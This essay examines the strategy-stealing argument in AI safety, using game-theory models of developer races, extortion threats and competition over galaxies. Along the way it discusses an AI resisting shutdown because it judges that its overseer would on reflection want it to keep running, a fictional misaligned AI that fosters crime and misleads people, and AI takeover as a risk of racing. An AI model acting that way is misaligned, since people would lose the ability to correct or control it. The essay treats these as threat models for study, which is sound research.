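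His main objection was that an AI safe enough to trust might be unable to match an unaligned one. Christiano hoped to build AIs that are *corrigible*, meaning that they accept correction and leave people in control, and that serve a user's short-term preferences instead of pursuing a long-term goal of their own. But users may overlook resources that will matter later, or reject a subtle plan because they don't understand it. An AI that defers to users when they make these mistakes will do worse than one that pursues a long-term goal with superhuman skill, especially if unaligned AIs can exploit the errors.

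Christiano replied that by a short-term preference he meant something like "acquire flexible influence that I can use to get what I want", rather than "start a car company". Dai pointed out that Christiano's earlier writing had described much narrower wishes, such as scheduling an appointment for Tuesday without inconveniencing anyone. Dai suspected that the phrase meant narrow wishes when the subject was safety and broad ones when it was competitiveness. Christiano said that the narrow designs were steps in training. The AI that people eventually used would serve the preferences they would have after careful thought, and it would learn from a still smarter AI that knew everything unaligned AIs know about which resources are useful.

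Dai asked what would happen if users failed to realize that some resource was valuable. Christiano answered that if a user expects other agents' resources to prove more useful than the ones his AI is gathering, the AI would serve him better by doing what they do. To show why this might not be enough, Dai described playing chess against a superhuman AI. He can see that his opponent is taking better positions, but knowing this doesn't help him do the same. His only remedy is to let his own AI choose every move, playing to win and ignoring any preferences he has about how to win.

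Christiano's approach makes the AI more competitive by relying on its judgment of what the user would want. Dai noted that such an AI might resist being shut down if it concluded, rightly or wrongly, that the person trying to shut it down would on reflection prefer it to keep running. Christiano allowed that AIs might have to be made to accept correction even where people would not want that on reflection, as a safeguard against error. An AI that always lets people shut it down is safer, but it also inherits more of the user's mistakes, the problem Dai had first raised. The two didn't resolve this, and Christiano eventually wrote that he wouldn't have time to continue.

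Deferring to humans can also help an AI. AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) describes a fictional struggle between an aligned AI, Elara-3, and two misaligned ones. Elara-3 has to ask permission before important decisions and won't break the law, while one of its opponents, Agent-4, encourages crime so that police forces will want its help. But Elara-3 can honestly argue that it is aligned, and human support gives it access to America's larger supply of computing power. This makes up for its initial weakness, and it eventually surpasses both opponents. The scenario is an informed guess, so it isn't evidence that human support outweighs the delay of asking permission. It does identify a resource that humans could withhold from an unaligned AI if they can tell which AI is which, though in the story Agent-4 persuades many people to ignore the truth.

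### One AI that serves every goal equally well

Evan Hubinger, an AI alignment researcher, uses "strategy stealing" to mean that a single AI is equally good at pursuing all the different things people might want from it. Lacking this property can matter even if the AI has no unaligned rival.

Suppose that two groups of people each hold half of the world's resources and use the same obedient AI. One group wants higher profits, and the AI multiplies its resources by ten. The other wants a wiser society, which is harder to measure, and the AI only doubles its resources. The first group now has 83% of the total and the second has 17%. The AI did what both groups asked and still shifted the future toward the values that were easiest to specify. Christiano had earlier called this kind of outcome "going out with a whimper".

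Hubinger's property concerns the same advantage for certain goals that Finnveden identified, but it gives developers something to aim for when building a system. He hoped they could check for it by separating the part of an AI that searches for good plans from the objective those plans serve. If the search works equally well for any objective, the AI won't favor some users' values over others'. One objection is that real AIs may not divide so cleanly, and that it may make little sense to call a search method neutral between goals without specifying the world it operates in. Another is that people could tell an AI not to push hard on the values it understands until it has learned the rest. In the example, that would mean asking the first group to accept slower growth while the AI caught up on wisdom.

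### Index funds and gradual disempowerment

More recently, people have used the strategy-stealing argument in a debate about *gradual disempowerment*, the possibility that humans lose influence bit by bit as AI replaces them in work, culture and government, without any AI seizing power. Raymond Douglas, who co-wrote the paper that made the case for this risk, listed the most prominent replies to that case in *Gradual Disempowerment: Concrete Research Projects* (2025). The first was that humans could use strategy stealing to keep pace with AIs, much as investors use index funds to keep pace with the market.

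An index fund buys a small piece of every company in a market. Someone who owns 1% of each receives 1% of the gains, whichever companies do best, without needing to understand why. Matching the overall mix of green and blue solar panels when nobody knows what color the sun will turn applies the same idea. Humans also wouldn't need to work out how an AI earns its money, so long as they could buy shares in whatever it does.

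*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) makes the economic case. When AI can do all jobs, humans will no longer earn wages, but some will still own capital, and superhuman AI can invest it for them. If AIs don't earn wages, all income goes to the owners of capital, who are human. If AIs do earn wages, competition from more copies may push their wages down to the cost of running an AI, and governments could tax anything above that. Either way, the human share of wealth need not fall, as long as misaligned AIs don't sabotage the investments.

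The essay acknowledges that this protects humans as a group but not every individual, since only a small fraction of people own much capital. It also describes how even the group's share might shrink. Some sensible people keep their money in the stock market, but others come to believe that AIs should have resources to use as they please, and give them some. Each transfer is voluntary, and the careful investors become a shrinking minority.

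*Individual AI representatives don't solve Gradual Disempowerement*, a 2025 reply from another co-author of the original paper, supposes that everyone has a personal AI that serves them faithfully. For illustration, it assigns individuals 60% of the power to act in today's world, and companies and states 20% each. Companies and states will also have AIs, which will be better than personal ones. Today a person who sues a large company may face more expensive lawyers, but the company still relies on human thinking, so a clever opponent can sometimes outwit it. A cheap personal AI would have much less chance against the best model running at full power. A company's AIs can also share information and follow one plan, while millions of personal AIs serve people who want different things.

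If power grew in proportion to what each party spent on AI, individuals together would still keep their 60%. The reply's argument works only if bigger spenders get more for each dollar, or if companies can coordinate better than individuals. Both are plausible, but the essay says it is still unclear how differences in ability affect bargains between AIs, and its author's group had to scale back experiments on the question for lack of money. The essay's remedy is a state committed to empowering its citizens, with personal AIs as a useful addition.

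Index funds also depend on courts and governments enforcing ownership. If they stop, a person with 1% of every company has nothing. Douglas expects that, by default, property rights will not hold in a way that lets humans keep their influence, and he notes that many attempts to model the transition assume they will.

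## Two developers and a risky button

Two of the eleven failures on Christiano's list arise because some outcomes are bad for everyone. In April 2026, Wei Dai posted a small game that illustrates one of them, recklessness. Its two players, A and B, can stand for developers racing to build powerful AI. At most one can win, and both may lose, for instance if a rushed system escapes everyone's control.

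| Outcome | A's payoff | B's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| A wins | 3 | 0 |
| B wins | 2 | 3 |
| Both lose | 0 | 0 |

A wants to win but thinks B's victory is two thirds as good as its own. B cares only about winning, so it considers A's victory as bad as a disaster.

A moves first and has three options. It can press a button that ends the game, with a 60% chance that A wins and a 40% chance that both lose. It can surrender, which gives B the win. Or it can pass the button to B, which then has the same options with the roles reversed. If both pass, each has a 50% chance of winning.

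### Solving the game backwards

A's best move depends on what B would do with the button. B would press it, because pressing would give B 0.6 × 3 = 1.8 on average, while passing would give 0.5 × 3 = 1.5 and surrendering would give nothing.

A can work this out in advance, and compares its own options:

- If A presses, it gets 0.6 × 3 = 1.8.
- If A passes, B presses and wins 60% of the time, so A gets 0.6 × 2 = 1.2.
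- If A surrenders, it gets 2.

A therefore surrenders, and B gets 3. Nobody presses the button, nothing is destroyed, and no other outcome would be better for both players. But B wins every time, even though A had the same button first. A would prefer that both pass, which would give it 2.5, but it can't count on B to pass.

The game fails the rescaling test. For any positive weights a and b, the weighted payoffs add up to 3a if A wins and 0 in a disaster, so the totals can't all be equal.

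A's regard for B doesn't explain this, because if disaster were impossible, the weights a = 3 and b = 1 would give a total of 9 whoever won, and the game would be constant-sum. When either A or B has to win, A's regard for B narrows the gap between winning and losing, but A still does better by winning and should play just as it would if it disliked B.

### Changing one feature at a time

If a failed press gives the win to the other player instead of ruining both, A presses. A gets 0.6 × 3 + 0.4 × 2 = 2.6 from pressing, 2.4 from passing (because B would press and might fail), and 2 from surrendering.

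Suppose that pressing the button again risks disaster, but A and B each value the other's victory at 2. Passing is then worth 2.5 to each developer, compared with 1.8 for pressing and 2 for surrendering. Both pass, and each wins half the time.

If neither player cares about the other's victory, B would press the button if it got the chance, leaving A with nothing. So A presses first, even though pressing carries a 40% chance of disaster.

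In the final version, Dai's payoffs stay the same but B moves first. If B passed, A would pass too, because 2.5 is more than A could get by pressing or surrendering. B therefore expects 1.5 from passing and 1.8 from pressing, so B presses. A gets 1.2 on average, and there is a 40% chance that both lose. Both players would be better off if B passed and A then surrendered, which would give A 2 and B 3. A would therefore benefit from a way to commit to surrendering, since a promise isn't enough: once B has passed, A would rather pass than keep it.

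| Version | What happens | A's payoff | B's payoff | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dai's game | A surrenders | 2 | 3 | 0% |
| A failed press gives the rival the win | A presses | 2.6 | 1.2 | 0% |
| Both value the other's win at 2 | Both pass | 2.5 | 2.5 | 0% |
| Neither values the other's win | A presses | 1.8 | 0 | 40% |
| B moves first | B presses | 1.2 | 1.8 | 40% |

Moving first can be an advantage, so the comparison is fairer if a coin toss decides who does. If disaster is impossible, each player then wins half the time, even though A cares about B and B doesn't care about A. If disaster is possible and neither player cares about the other, each wins 30% of the time and both lose the other 40%. With Dai's payoffs, B wins 80% of the time, both lose 20% of the time, and A never wins. The careful player is at a disadvantage only when disaster is possible and the players are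 unequally concerned about it.

### Could the careful player copy the reckless one?

Christiano described recklessness as giving some agents risky strategies that cautious agents cannot copy. In Dai's game, however, A can copy B by pressing the button whenever it gets the chance. If A does this and a coin flip decides who goes first, A and B each win 30% of the time. Taken literally, the strategy-stealing assumption holds here, because A has a strategy that gets it as much influence as B.

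A can copy B but doesn't want to, because copying B raises the chance of disaster from 20% to 40% and lowers A's average payoff from 1.6 to 1.5. A developer in this position can have equal influence or a better expected outcome by its own standards, but not both.

A reputation for recklessness is easier to copy. A surrenders in the original game because it knows B would press. Suppose A thinks B might be a careful player who values A's victory at 2 and would pass. If the chance of that is above about 62%, A does better by passing than by surrendering. A careful B would therefore like A to think B is reckless, because B gets 3 if A surrenders and only 2.5 if both pass. But if careful and reckless players both claim to be reckless, A learns nothing from the claim and needs other evidence.

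A's disadvantage also depends on how dangerous the button is. In the next table A moves first and the payoffs are Dai's, but the chance that a press succeeds varies.

| Chance that a press succeeds | What happens | Winner | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | Both pass | Either, with equal chances | 0% |
| 60% | A surrenders | B | 0% |
| 70% | A presses | A, if the press succeeds | 30% |
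| 90% | A presses | A, if the press succeeds | 10% |

Even B would rather wait if the chance that the button is safe is below 50%, and A would rather gamble than surrender if it is above two thirds. A surrenders only when the chance is between those values. Raising it from 60% to 70% therefore increases the chance of disaster from zero to 30%, because A no longer finds pressing the button too dangerous.

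A also surrenders only if it cares a good deal about B's victory. At Dai's 60%, it must value that victory at more than 1.8, or 60% of the value it places on its own. If it valued B's victory at 1.5, it would still press the button, so a moderate concern for B would leave the risk the same as no concern at all.

### What surrender has to achieve

Dai pointed out that negotiation is easy in his game, in that the players reach an efficient outcome without taking any risk. But the careful player still does worse, by an amount that depends on which bargains are possible, and the game allows only complete surrender or none.

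Suppose A could offer B a binding lottery for the win before either pressed the button. B expects 1.8 from pressing, so it would accept a lottery that gave it slightly more than a 60% chance of winning. A would keep a chance of almost 40% and expect about 2.4, nearly as much as if both had passed. If B set the terms, it could demand a certain win, because A would rather concede than press or let B press. A's chance of winning therefore lies between zero and 40%, depending on who can make the last offer.

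The game also assumes that the danger ends when A surrenders. In a real race, B would still have to build the system, and might lose control of it even without a rival. If B's unhurried project had a chance r of ending in disaster, surrendering would be worth 2 × (1 − r) to A. Once r is above 10%, that is less than the 1.8 from pressing the button, so A should gamble on its own project. To justify surrendering, A therefore has to believe both that B would take a 40% risk under pressure and that B would be very safe when left alone.

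*Pause from behind losing heroically* argues that, in a related race, a developer who is behind and cannot win should stop and show the leader convincingly that it has stopped. It will lose either way, but stopping reduces the risk of an AI takeover. The leader can then slow down too, because it will win either way. There are exceptions if the trailing developer expects to benefit from having a second-best AI, or thinks the leader is so evil that it would prefer an AI takeover to the leader winning.

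A developer who gives way loses less in that race than in Dai's, where A gives up a 60% chance of winning. In May 2026, the essay's author added a note mostly withdrawing the argument, saying that AI progress might not be smooth enough for the scenario and that a short pause would be far too short to solve alignment. The second point is the same difficulty as a large r, since surrender achieves little if the winner is likely to lose control anyway.

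### Is recklessness a small problem?

Christiano thought recklessness wasn't a big deal, because it seemed much easier to cause extinction by trying to kill everyone than by accident. Fewer people are trying to kill everyone than are taking careless risks, but he didn't think the difference was large enough to make accidents the greater danger. He added that this could change with technology, and that he could easily be wrong even about the technology of 2019.

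The comparison depends on two ratios. Suppose a deliberate attempt to kill everyone is 100 times as likely to succeed as a reckless project is to kill everyone by accident. Accidents are still the greater danger if there are more than 100 reckless projects for every deliberate attempt. That isn't hard to imagine for AI, since a powerful system could earn its developer enormous profits and very few people want everyone dead.

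AI also blurs the line between accidental and deliberate harm. If a developer accidentally releases an AI that wants to get rid of humans, the accident leads to a deliberate attempt by something that may be far more capable than any human murderer. Christiano treated the failure to align AI as a separate item, so his low estimate for recklessness may leave this case out. But recklessness and failed alignment are hard to separate in a race, where the main reckless thing a developer can do is build an AI before knowing how to align it.

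His reason also doesn't address Dai's point. It concerns how often recklessness would cause extinction, but in Dai's original game it never does. B wins without an accident because A believes that B would gamble.

On the other hand, the table of success rates gives Christiano's conclusion some support. B gains from its recklessness without pressing only when the button is dangerous enough to deter A but safe enough to tempt B. With Dai's payoffs, that means a success rate between 50% and 67%. Many technologies may fall outside such a range, either so dangerous that even selfish developers would wait or safe enough that careful ones would go ahead. Nobody knows where advanced AI falls. Developers who disagree about the odds could also behave as differently as A and B even if they cared about the same things. If A thought a press had a 60% chance of success and B thought it had 90%, B would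 press even if it valued A's victory at 2, since it would expect 2.7 from pressing and 2.5 from passing.

### Turning down an investment

In 2025, Dai gave an example of the same problem from his own life. He had declined an invitation to invest in the AI company Anthropic's first funding round, which valued it at $1 billion, because he did not want to add to the risk of an existential catastrophe or signal that starting another AI lab was a good idea. By the time he wrote, Anthropic was planning a round at $170 billion. He asked how he was supposed to copy a misaligned AI that gains resources in a way he considers unethical.

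Returns of that size could quickly erode a majority. Imagine 100 investors with equal fortunes. Ninety-nine refuse to buy shares in an AI company and double their money elsewhere, while the other puts everything into the company and multiplies their money by 170 (ignoring the dilution of early shares in later funding rounds). That investor goes from 1% of the group's wealth to 46%.

Whether this is an example of the button game depends on what effect the investment would have had. One reader told Dai that his money would have been trivial next to the company's other funding, and that he could have invested while publicly stating his objections. If so, refusing to invest made nobody safer, and only his scruples kept him from copying the other investors. The example would then belong under the last of Christiano's eleven failures, that people want things other than influence.

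Another reader disagreed, arguing that early investors make much more difference than late ones and that the apparent support of people worried about safety had helped the company recruit its first staff. A critic who invested might also have to keep quiet to be let into later rounds, and would lose money from any regulation that hurt the company. On this view, investing increases the risk to everyone, and the careful investor is in A's position, able to copy the strategy but unwilling to impose that risk.

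Someone later asked Dai whether he regretted the decision, given how much good he could have done with 350 times the money. He said he didn't, partly because he had trouble finding people or projects he could trust to do more good than harm with it. This is a different limit on strategy stealing, since even flexible influence is worth less to someone whose aims are hard to delegate.

### Does the argument assume a zero-sum world?

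Generalizing from the button game, Dai was puzzled that strategy stealing had so much influence among people who work on AI safety, when he said the world in general and technological races in particular are "obviously" not zero-sum. He named Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, as an example. One reader agreed, and found it odd that people often cite the assumption as if it were a theorem when even Christiano was hesitant when he first stated it.

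Another reader defended the way people use the argument. In this reader's experience, those who bring up strategy stealing don't take it for granted. They examine why it might fail in a given situation and how much each reason matters. Some situations are close to zero-sum, and where one isn't, it helps to keep track of why. The argument then serves as a baseline, which people can correct for the ways the situation differs. Greenblatt's own comments on a talk about whether good values can survive competition fit this description, since he proposed two more ways that strategy stealing could fail.

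The same reader objected that Dai's game covered at most two of the eleven failures on Christiano's list, the two that depend on whether the contest is zero-sum. Dai had introduced the game as a reason why strategy stealing fails "even for consequentialists", people who judge actions only by their results. A fits that description, since its only objection to pressing the button is that the likely results are worse. But only one of the other nine failures depends on people caring about something besides results, so the remaining eight could affect consequentialists even in a zero-sum contest.

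The objection is fair, but it doesn't settle how much the two failures matter. Dai's criticism was about races, where people mainly fear a disaster that hurts everyone, and one serious failure is enough to make a baseline misleading.

Another change to the button game shows when the baseline works. Suppose some failed presses end in disaster and the rest give the other player the win. With no disasters, the game is constant-sum and A presses if it moves first. As the share of disasters rises, the game moves further from constant-sum, but A keeps pressing until the chance of disaster reaches 30%. Up to that point, A and B win equally often if a coin decides who goes first, as the baseline predicts. Beyond it, A surrenders whenever it moves first.

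So a contest can be far from zero-sum and still give both sides equal influence, but a slightly larger risk can then take away most of one side's influence. Correcting the baseline in proportion to the risk would give the wrong answer both below and above the threshold. The baseline also doesn't account for the disasters themselves, which are the greater loss. Strategy stealing works perfectly in this game when there is a 29% chance of a disaster in which both players lose.

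Whether the game is constant-sum also depends on who counts as a player. A reader of *Pause from behind losing heroically* suggested treating a superintelligent AI as a new player with interests of its own, because a country that built one would not simply own it. If the disaster in Dai's game is a takeover by an AI that values its own victory at 1, then weighting the payoffs by 3 for A, 1 for B and 9 for the AI gives a total of 9 in every outcome, so the three-player game is constant-sum.

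That doesn't rescue the strategy-stealing argument, because Taylor's theorem also requires symmetry, and this AI gets its chance only when somebody presses the button. But it does show that a zero-sum contest among three players can leave two of them with a strong common interest. A developer could be right that the race is zero-sum, in that whatever one party gains another must lose, and still have a strong reason to make a deal with its rival.

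Greenblatt replied to Dai that the contest becomes mostly unit-sum for people who care mainly about long-run resources, but only once alignment is almost completely solved. He agreed that strategy stealing can fail before then. The button game is about that earlier period, when a developer can still lose control of what it builds, so Greenblatt and Dai disagree less about the race than Dai's charge suggests.

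## A small group that threatens to destroy everything

The danger in Dai's button game came from haste, but Christiano's list also includes deliberate threats. In his example, 99% of agents hold one set of values and 1% hold another, and the 1% threaten to destroy the world unless everyone agrees to split it evenly.

If the majority believes the threat, it does better by giving in, since half the world is better than nothing. The majority can copy the weapon, but it can't get the other half back by making the same threat, because destruction would cost it 99% of the world and the minority only 1%. The majority's threat also changes nothing if the minority is already certain to destroy everything when refused.

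### What each side gets if talks fail

How much the minority can extract depends on the *disagreement point*, which is what each side gets if talks fail. Nash (1950), in *The Bargaining Problem*, proposed a rule that picks a single bargain, taking this point as given. Kuhn, Harsanyi and colleagues (1994), in *The Work of John Nash in Game Theory*, list the four conditions behind it. Rescaling the payoffs must not change the bargain, no other bargain may be better for both sides, removing options the two sides would not have chosen must make no difference, and two sides in identical positions must do equally well. The only rule that meets all four conditions is to choose the bargain that maximizes the product of the two sides' gains over their disagreement payoffs. This bargain is called the *Nash bargaining solution*.

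The rule is easy to apply when payoffs are linear, meaning that twice as much of the world is twice as good. Suppose that if talks fail, the majority gets a fraction d₁ of the world and the minority gets d₂. A deal then creates a surplus of 1 − d₁ − d₂. The two sides' gains add up to this surplus, so the product of the gains is largest when they are equal. Each side therefore gets its disagreement payoff (d₁ or d₂) plus half the surplus.

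Without a threat, both sides keep what they have if talks fail, so there is no surplus to divide and the split stays at 99 to 1. If the majority believes the threat and it is certain to destroy everything, both sides get nothing when talks fail, so the surplus is the whole world and they split it 50 to 50. If the threat has a 10% chance of destroying everything and otherwise leaves both sides as they were, the minority's expected share if talks fail is 0.9%. The surplus is 10%, and the minority gets half of it, for a total of 0.9% + 5% = 5.9%.

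| Chance that the threat destroys everything | Majority's and minority's average payoffs if talks fail | Split they agree on |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 99% and 1% | 99 to 1 |
| 1% | 98% and 1% | 98.5 to 1.5 |
| 10% | 89.1% and 0.9% | 94.1 to 5.9 |
| 50% | 49.5% and 0.5% | 74.5 to 25.5 |
| 100% | 0% and 0% | 50 to 50 |

Each percentage point of danger moves about half a percentage point of the world to the minority, no matter who creates the danger. If the minority had no weapon and the majority threatened to destroy everything with a 10% chance, the majority would still end up with 94.1%. A threat to destroy everything moves the split closer to even, so only the smaller side can gain from it.

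The majority could get less than an even split if it values the first tenth of the universe far more than the last, as many people would. If its payoff is the square root of its share, a quarter of the universe is half as good as all of it, so it will give up more to avoid losing everything. When the minority's payoff is linear, Nash's rule gives the majority only a third and the minority the rest.

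These results, however, treat the majority as one bargainer. The usual extension of Nash's rule to many parties maximizes the product of everyone's gains. If all 100 agents had to consent separately, 99 of them valued the majority's total share x, and refusal were certain to lead to destruction, that product would be x⁹⁹(1 − x). It is largest when x is 0.99, so the minority would get 1%, no more than it would without the threat. Nash's rule doesn't determine whether the majority counts as one party or 99. The minority has some reason to treat the 99 as one, since they want the same thing and would lose the same thing by refusing, but the 50% and 5.9% figures are illustrations rather than forecasts.

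### Choosing a threat

Nash's 1950 rule covered bargains in which neither side can affect the other without its consent. *Two-Person Cooperative Games* (Nash, 1953) extended the theory to threats. *Bargaining, Reputation, and Equilibrium Selection in Repeated Games with Contracts* (Abreu and Pearce, 2007) describes the extension as a two-stage game. Each side first chooses what it will do if talks fail, and the two choices determine the disagreement point. The sides then divide the world by the 1950 rule.

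With linear payoffs, the minority's final share is 1/2 − (d₁ − d₂)/2, so the first stage matters only through d₁ − d₂, the majority's lead if talks fail. The minority wants to shrink this lead and the majority wants to widen it, which makes the choice of threats a zero-sum contest, even though the whole game is not. Kalai and Kalai (2011), in *Cooperation in Two Person Games, Revisited*, show that every two-person game in which the players can pay each other divides into a zero-sum part and a part where their interests coincide. Here, the shared interest is the world's survival, and the zero-sum part is the contest over the lead.

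Destroying everything would cut the majority's lead from 98 percentage points to zero, so threatening it helps the minority but not the majority. The majority needs to threaten something that would hurt the minority more than itself, such as confiscating the minority's 1%. But confiscation would gain the majority at most one percentage point, and nothing if the minority could still destroy everything in response.

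### Making the threat believable

So far, the majority has believed the minority's threat. Suppose instead that the majority refuses the demand and waits. The minority can then destroy everything and get nothing, or do nothing and keep its 1%, which it prefers. A majority that foresees this will refuse, and the split stays at 99 to 1.

Nash's theory excludes this by assumption. In the seminar that Kuhn chaired, Harsanyi explained that players in Nash's cooperative games can make enforceable agreements and irrevocable threats. Myerson (2009), in *Learning from Schelling's Strategy of Conflict*, credits the economist Thomas Schelling with making game theorists ask how anyone can commit to a threat.

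Schelling (1956), in *An Essay on Bargaining*, argued that the power to constrain an opponent may depend on the power to bind oneself. His example is a buyer who would pay up to $20,000 for a house but can get it for less by making his own options worse. He makes an enforceable bet with a third party that he will forfeit $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. Any higher price would cost him over $21,000 in total, so the seller can accept $16,000 or lose the sale.

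The minority could bind itself in a similar way, by building a machine that it can't switch off or by handing the decision to someone whose pay depends on carrying out the threat. Or it could appear not to care about the consequences. As Schelling put it, a man who says he will stab himself on your porch unless you give him $10 is more likely to get the money if his eyes are bloodshot.

A smaller threat may be easier to believe. The minority might build a machine that has a 10% chance of destroying everything if the majority refuses. Running it would lower the minority's expected share by 0.1 percentage points, while under Nash's rule the threat would raise that share by 4.9 points.

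The minority's share also depends on who commits first. Schelling imagined a culture in which anyone can make a binding final offer, and the first to make one wins. With the 10% machine in place, refusal leaves the majority with 89.1% on average, so a minority that made the first final offer could demand almost 10.9%. If the majority went first, it could offer barely more than the 0.9% that the minority expects if they reach no deal. Nash's 5.9% is halfway between 0.9% and 10.9%.

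People often back up a threat by staking their reputation on it. A union may accept a costly strike so that employers take its next threat seriously. This doesn't work for a threat to destroy everything, because nobody would survive to take the next threat seriously. Abreu and Pearce show how reputation can support other threats. In their model, two players bargain over time, can sign enforceable contracts, and each have a very small chance of being too stubborn ever to compromise. Each player can get almost the share that Nash's theory of threats predicts by imitating a stubborn type, who demands exactly that share and carries out the threatened action in every round until the other gives in. A minority could do the same by destroying one star system after another, but not with a weapon that ends the bargaining at once.

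The majority can also make the threat believable by mistake. Christiano suggested that a majority could work together to shut down unaligned AIs. If an AI expects that to happen, it no longer has 1% to protect, so it loses nothing by carrying out its threat.

### Refusing to give in

The majority could adopt a policy of refusing all such demands. Schelling noted that the threatened party can also bind itself, as long as it does so before the threatener does. For example, police officers carry numbered tickets that they can't erase. Once an officer has written down the license number, he can no longer let the driver off, so the driver has no reason to threaten him.

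The danger is that both sides commit. Suppose that despite the majority's policy of refusing, there is a chance q that the minority makes the threat and carries it out. The majority then expects to keep 0.99 × (1 − q) of the world. If the alternative is to hand over half the world, refusing is better as long as q is below about 49%. If the minority demands 5%, refusing is better only when q is below about 4%. A sensible extortionist therefore asks for little. But giving 5% to one group invites others to try, and ten such concessions would add up to half the world.

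A softer policy would be to give in occasionally, but too rarely to make threats worthwhile. If the minority is bound to carry out its threat when refused, a demand for half the world is worth making whenever the majority gives in more than 2% of the time, because the minority risks only its 1%. To deter a demand for 5%, the majority would have to refuse at least 80% of the time. This policy works better against someone with a lot to lose, because even a modest chance of refusal deters them.

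Refusal also can't deter people who would gain from the dangerous act itself. Schelling distinguished a threat of mutual harm, which the threatener would rather not carry out, from a statement of what someone would want to do anyway. In the button game, B presses because pressing is its best option, and it would press even if A ignored everything B said.

### Taking away the weapon

If the minority can't destroy the world, it doesn't matter who commits first. Cutting the chance of destruction from 10% to 5% would gain the majority about 2.5 points in the bargain and make disaster less likely if talks failed. Spreading out also helps, because with linear payoffs, a weapon that is certain to destroy a tenth of everything has the same bargaining value as one with a 10% chance of destroying everything.

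But prevention has to cover every group, however small. Under Nash's rule, a group with a millionth of the world's resources and a certain, credible threat would get half, just as a group with 1% would. Watching everyone closely enough to stop this might require control that the majority would hate to live under. And a group that expects to lose its weapon soon has a reason to make its threat now.

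Greenblatt told Dai that the contest becomes mostly unit-sum, but named *vacuum decay*, the most extreme case, as an exception. Physicists don't know whether empty space is in its lowest possible energy state. If it isn't, a bubble of lower-energy space could form and expand at nearly the speed of light, destroying everything it reached. Nobody knows whether such a bubble could be started on purpose. If it could, defenders would get almost no warning, and spreading out would protect only places so distant that the expansion of the universe would keep the bubble from ever reaching them.

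Several tiny groups might have such a weapon at once. If nine of them each made a certain threat against a united majority, the many-party version of Nash's rule would give each of the ten bargainers a tenth of the world. Vacuum decay may well be impossible, but Dai's reply to Greenblatt about war applies here too. He argued that the mere possibility of destruction gives ruthless groups a bargaining tool that others can't copy, even if nobody ever uses it.

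### Making a carried-out threat less destructive

The two sides could instead agree in advance to limit the damage if talks fail. Since the bargain depends only on the difference between their disagreement payoffs, raising both payoffs by the same amount doesn't change it. Suppose they agree that if talks fail, they will waste a fifth of the world and take 40% each, rather than have the minority destroy it all. Nash's rule still gives each side half, but failure does much less damage. If the minority was certain to carry out the original threat, both sides should sign this agreement.

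If the minority might have been bluffing, the majority could lose badly by signing. The minority would have got nothing by carrying out its original threat. Under the agreement, it would get 40% if talks failed, so it would prefer that to keeping its 1%. The agreement would make a doubtful threat believable, and other groups would learn that they could make threats at little risk to themselves.

The agreement also has to hold after talks fail, when the majority must hand over 40% of the world to a group whose demand it has just refused. An authority strong enough to enforce that transfer could probably have stopped the threat.

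## A race to settle other galaxies

Greenblatt claims that the contest becomes mostly unit-sum once alignment is almost solved, because people would then be competing for the matter and energy of distant galaxies. Apart from rare exceptions such as vacuum decay, the total is fixed, and if one group settles a galaxy, the others can't have it.

If strategy stealing works anywhere, it should work in a race to settle other galaxies. Dai still saw three reasons to doubt that the total value of the resources is fixed: groups might use up resources in the race to claim them, wars might destroy them, and they might be worth more combined than divided.

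### Burning the cosmic commons

The idea of a ruinous race comes from the economist Robin Hanson. His *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (1998) models settlers who spread from star to star. They build up a colony, launch probes toward more distant stars, and start again wherever a probe survives. Nobody enforces property rights in unsettled systems, so each belongs to whoever lands first. Hanson also assumed that settlers' values vary or change, and that settlement continues for many generations. The settlers at the front will then be those who advance at the highest speed anyone can sustain, whatever the first settlers wanted, because those who stop for anything else fall behind.

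At that front, only one probe from each colony survives on average. If two survived, the colony could have launched earlier or aimed farther, accepted heavier losses, and pulled ahead. Tough probes are therefore extremely valuable. If a plain probe has a one in a trillion chance of surviving the trip, a probe that faces half the risk over each stretch has a one in a million chance, so a colony needs to launch only a million of them, rather than a trillion, to expect one survivor.

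Hanson compared the front to a wildfire that burns the kindling and leaves the slow-burning trunks mostly untouched. His paper doesn't estimate what fraction of resources the settlers destroy, though its title suggests general ruin, and it allows for large regions full of unused matter. A commenter on Dai's post who had studied the question noted that the fraction could be below a millionth, for instance if settlers used up only the starlight given off during the race. This commenter had once thought that uncoordinated settlers would probably waste most of a galaxy's resources, but now put the probability at about 30%.

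The model also needs many generations for selection to work. Anders Sandberg's *Space races* (2018) points out that probes able to cross very long distances would make few stops, giving selection few chances to operate. Hanson (2008) wrote that our descendants' behavior will depend on how strongly they coordinate during a crucial era.

### Dai's two galaxies

Dai offered a simpler model that has only one generation and no selection. A and B each own half of one galaxy and compete for a second. A spends x of what it owns on the race and B spends y, and each side's share of the second galaxy equals its share of the total spending. A therefore ends with

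(0.5 − x) + x/(x + y).

Each extra unit A spends reduces what it keeps of the first galaxy by one unit and raises its share of the second at the rate y/(x + y)². A should spend until that rate falls to 1. B is in the same position, so x and y are equal, the condition becomes 1/(4x) = 1, and both spend 0.25. Each keeps 0.25 of the first galaxy and wins half of the second, for a total of 0.75.

If both had spent only a token amount, they would have split the second galaxy and ended with about 1 each. But if B spends only a token amount, A can take nearly all of the second galaxy by spending a little more, so neither can safely hold back alone.

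Two equal competitors still finish equal in this race, but they waste a quarter of all the resources. More competitors waste more. If 100 groups each own a hundredth of the first galaxy, each spends 99% of its share, and almost all of the first galaxy is used up.

Parity can also fail without any difference in values if the two sides start with unequal resources. Suppose a united humanity owns 99% of the first galaxy and an unaligned AI owns 1%. The AI's best strategy is to spend all of its 0.01 galaxies on the race, and humanity's best reply is to spend 0.09. The AI then wins a tenth of the second galaxy and ends with about 5% of all remaining resources. Humans could hold it to 1% by forming 99 equal groups that each spend everything, as the AI does, but they would then end with 0.99 galaxies instead of 1.80.

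### A rival that doesn't mind the cost

If A and B again start with equal halves, but B cares only about how much of the second galaxy it captures, B will spend its whole 0.5 because it has no other use for it. A does best by spending x, where 0.5/(x + 0.5)² = 1, so x ≈ 0.21. A then wins 29% of the second galaxy and ends with about 0.59.

| Case | A spends | B spends | A's share of the second galaxy | A ends with | B ends with |
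|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both spend a token amount | about 0 | about 0 | 50% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Both value what they keep | 0.25 | 0.25 | 50% | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| B cares only about capture | 0.21 | 0.50 | 29% | 0.59 | 0.71 |
| B cares only about capture, and A copies it | 0.50 | 0.50 | 50% | 0.50 | 0.50 |

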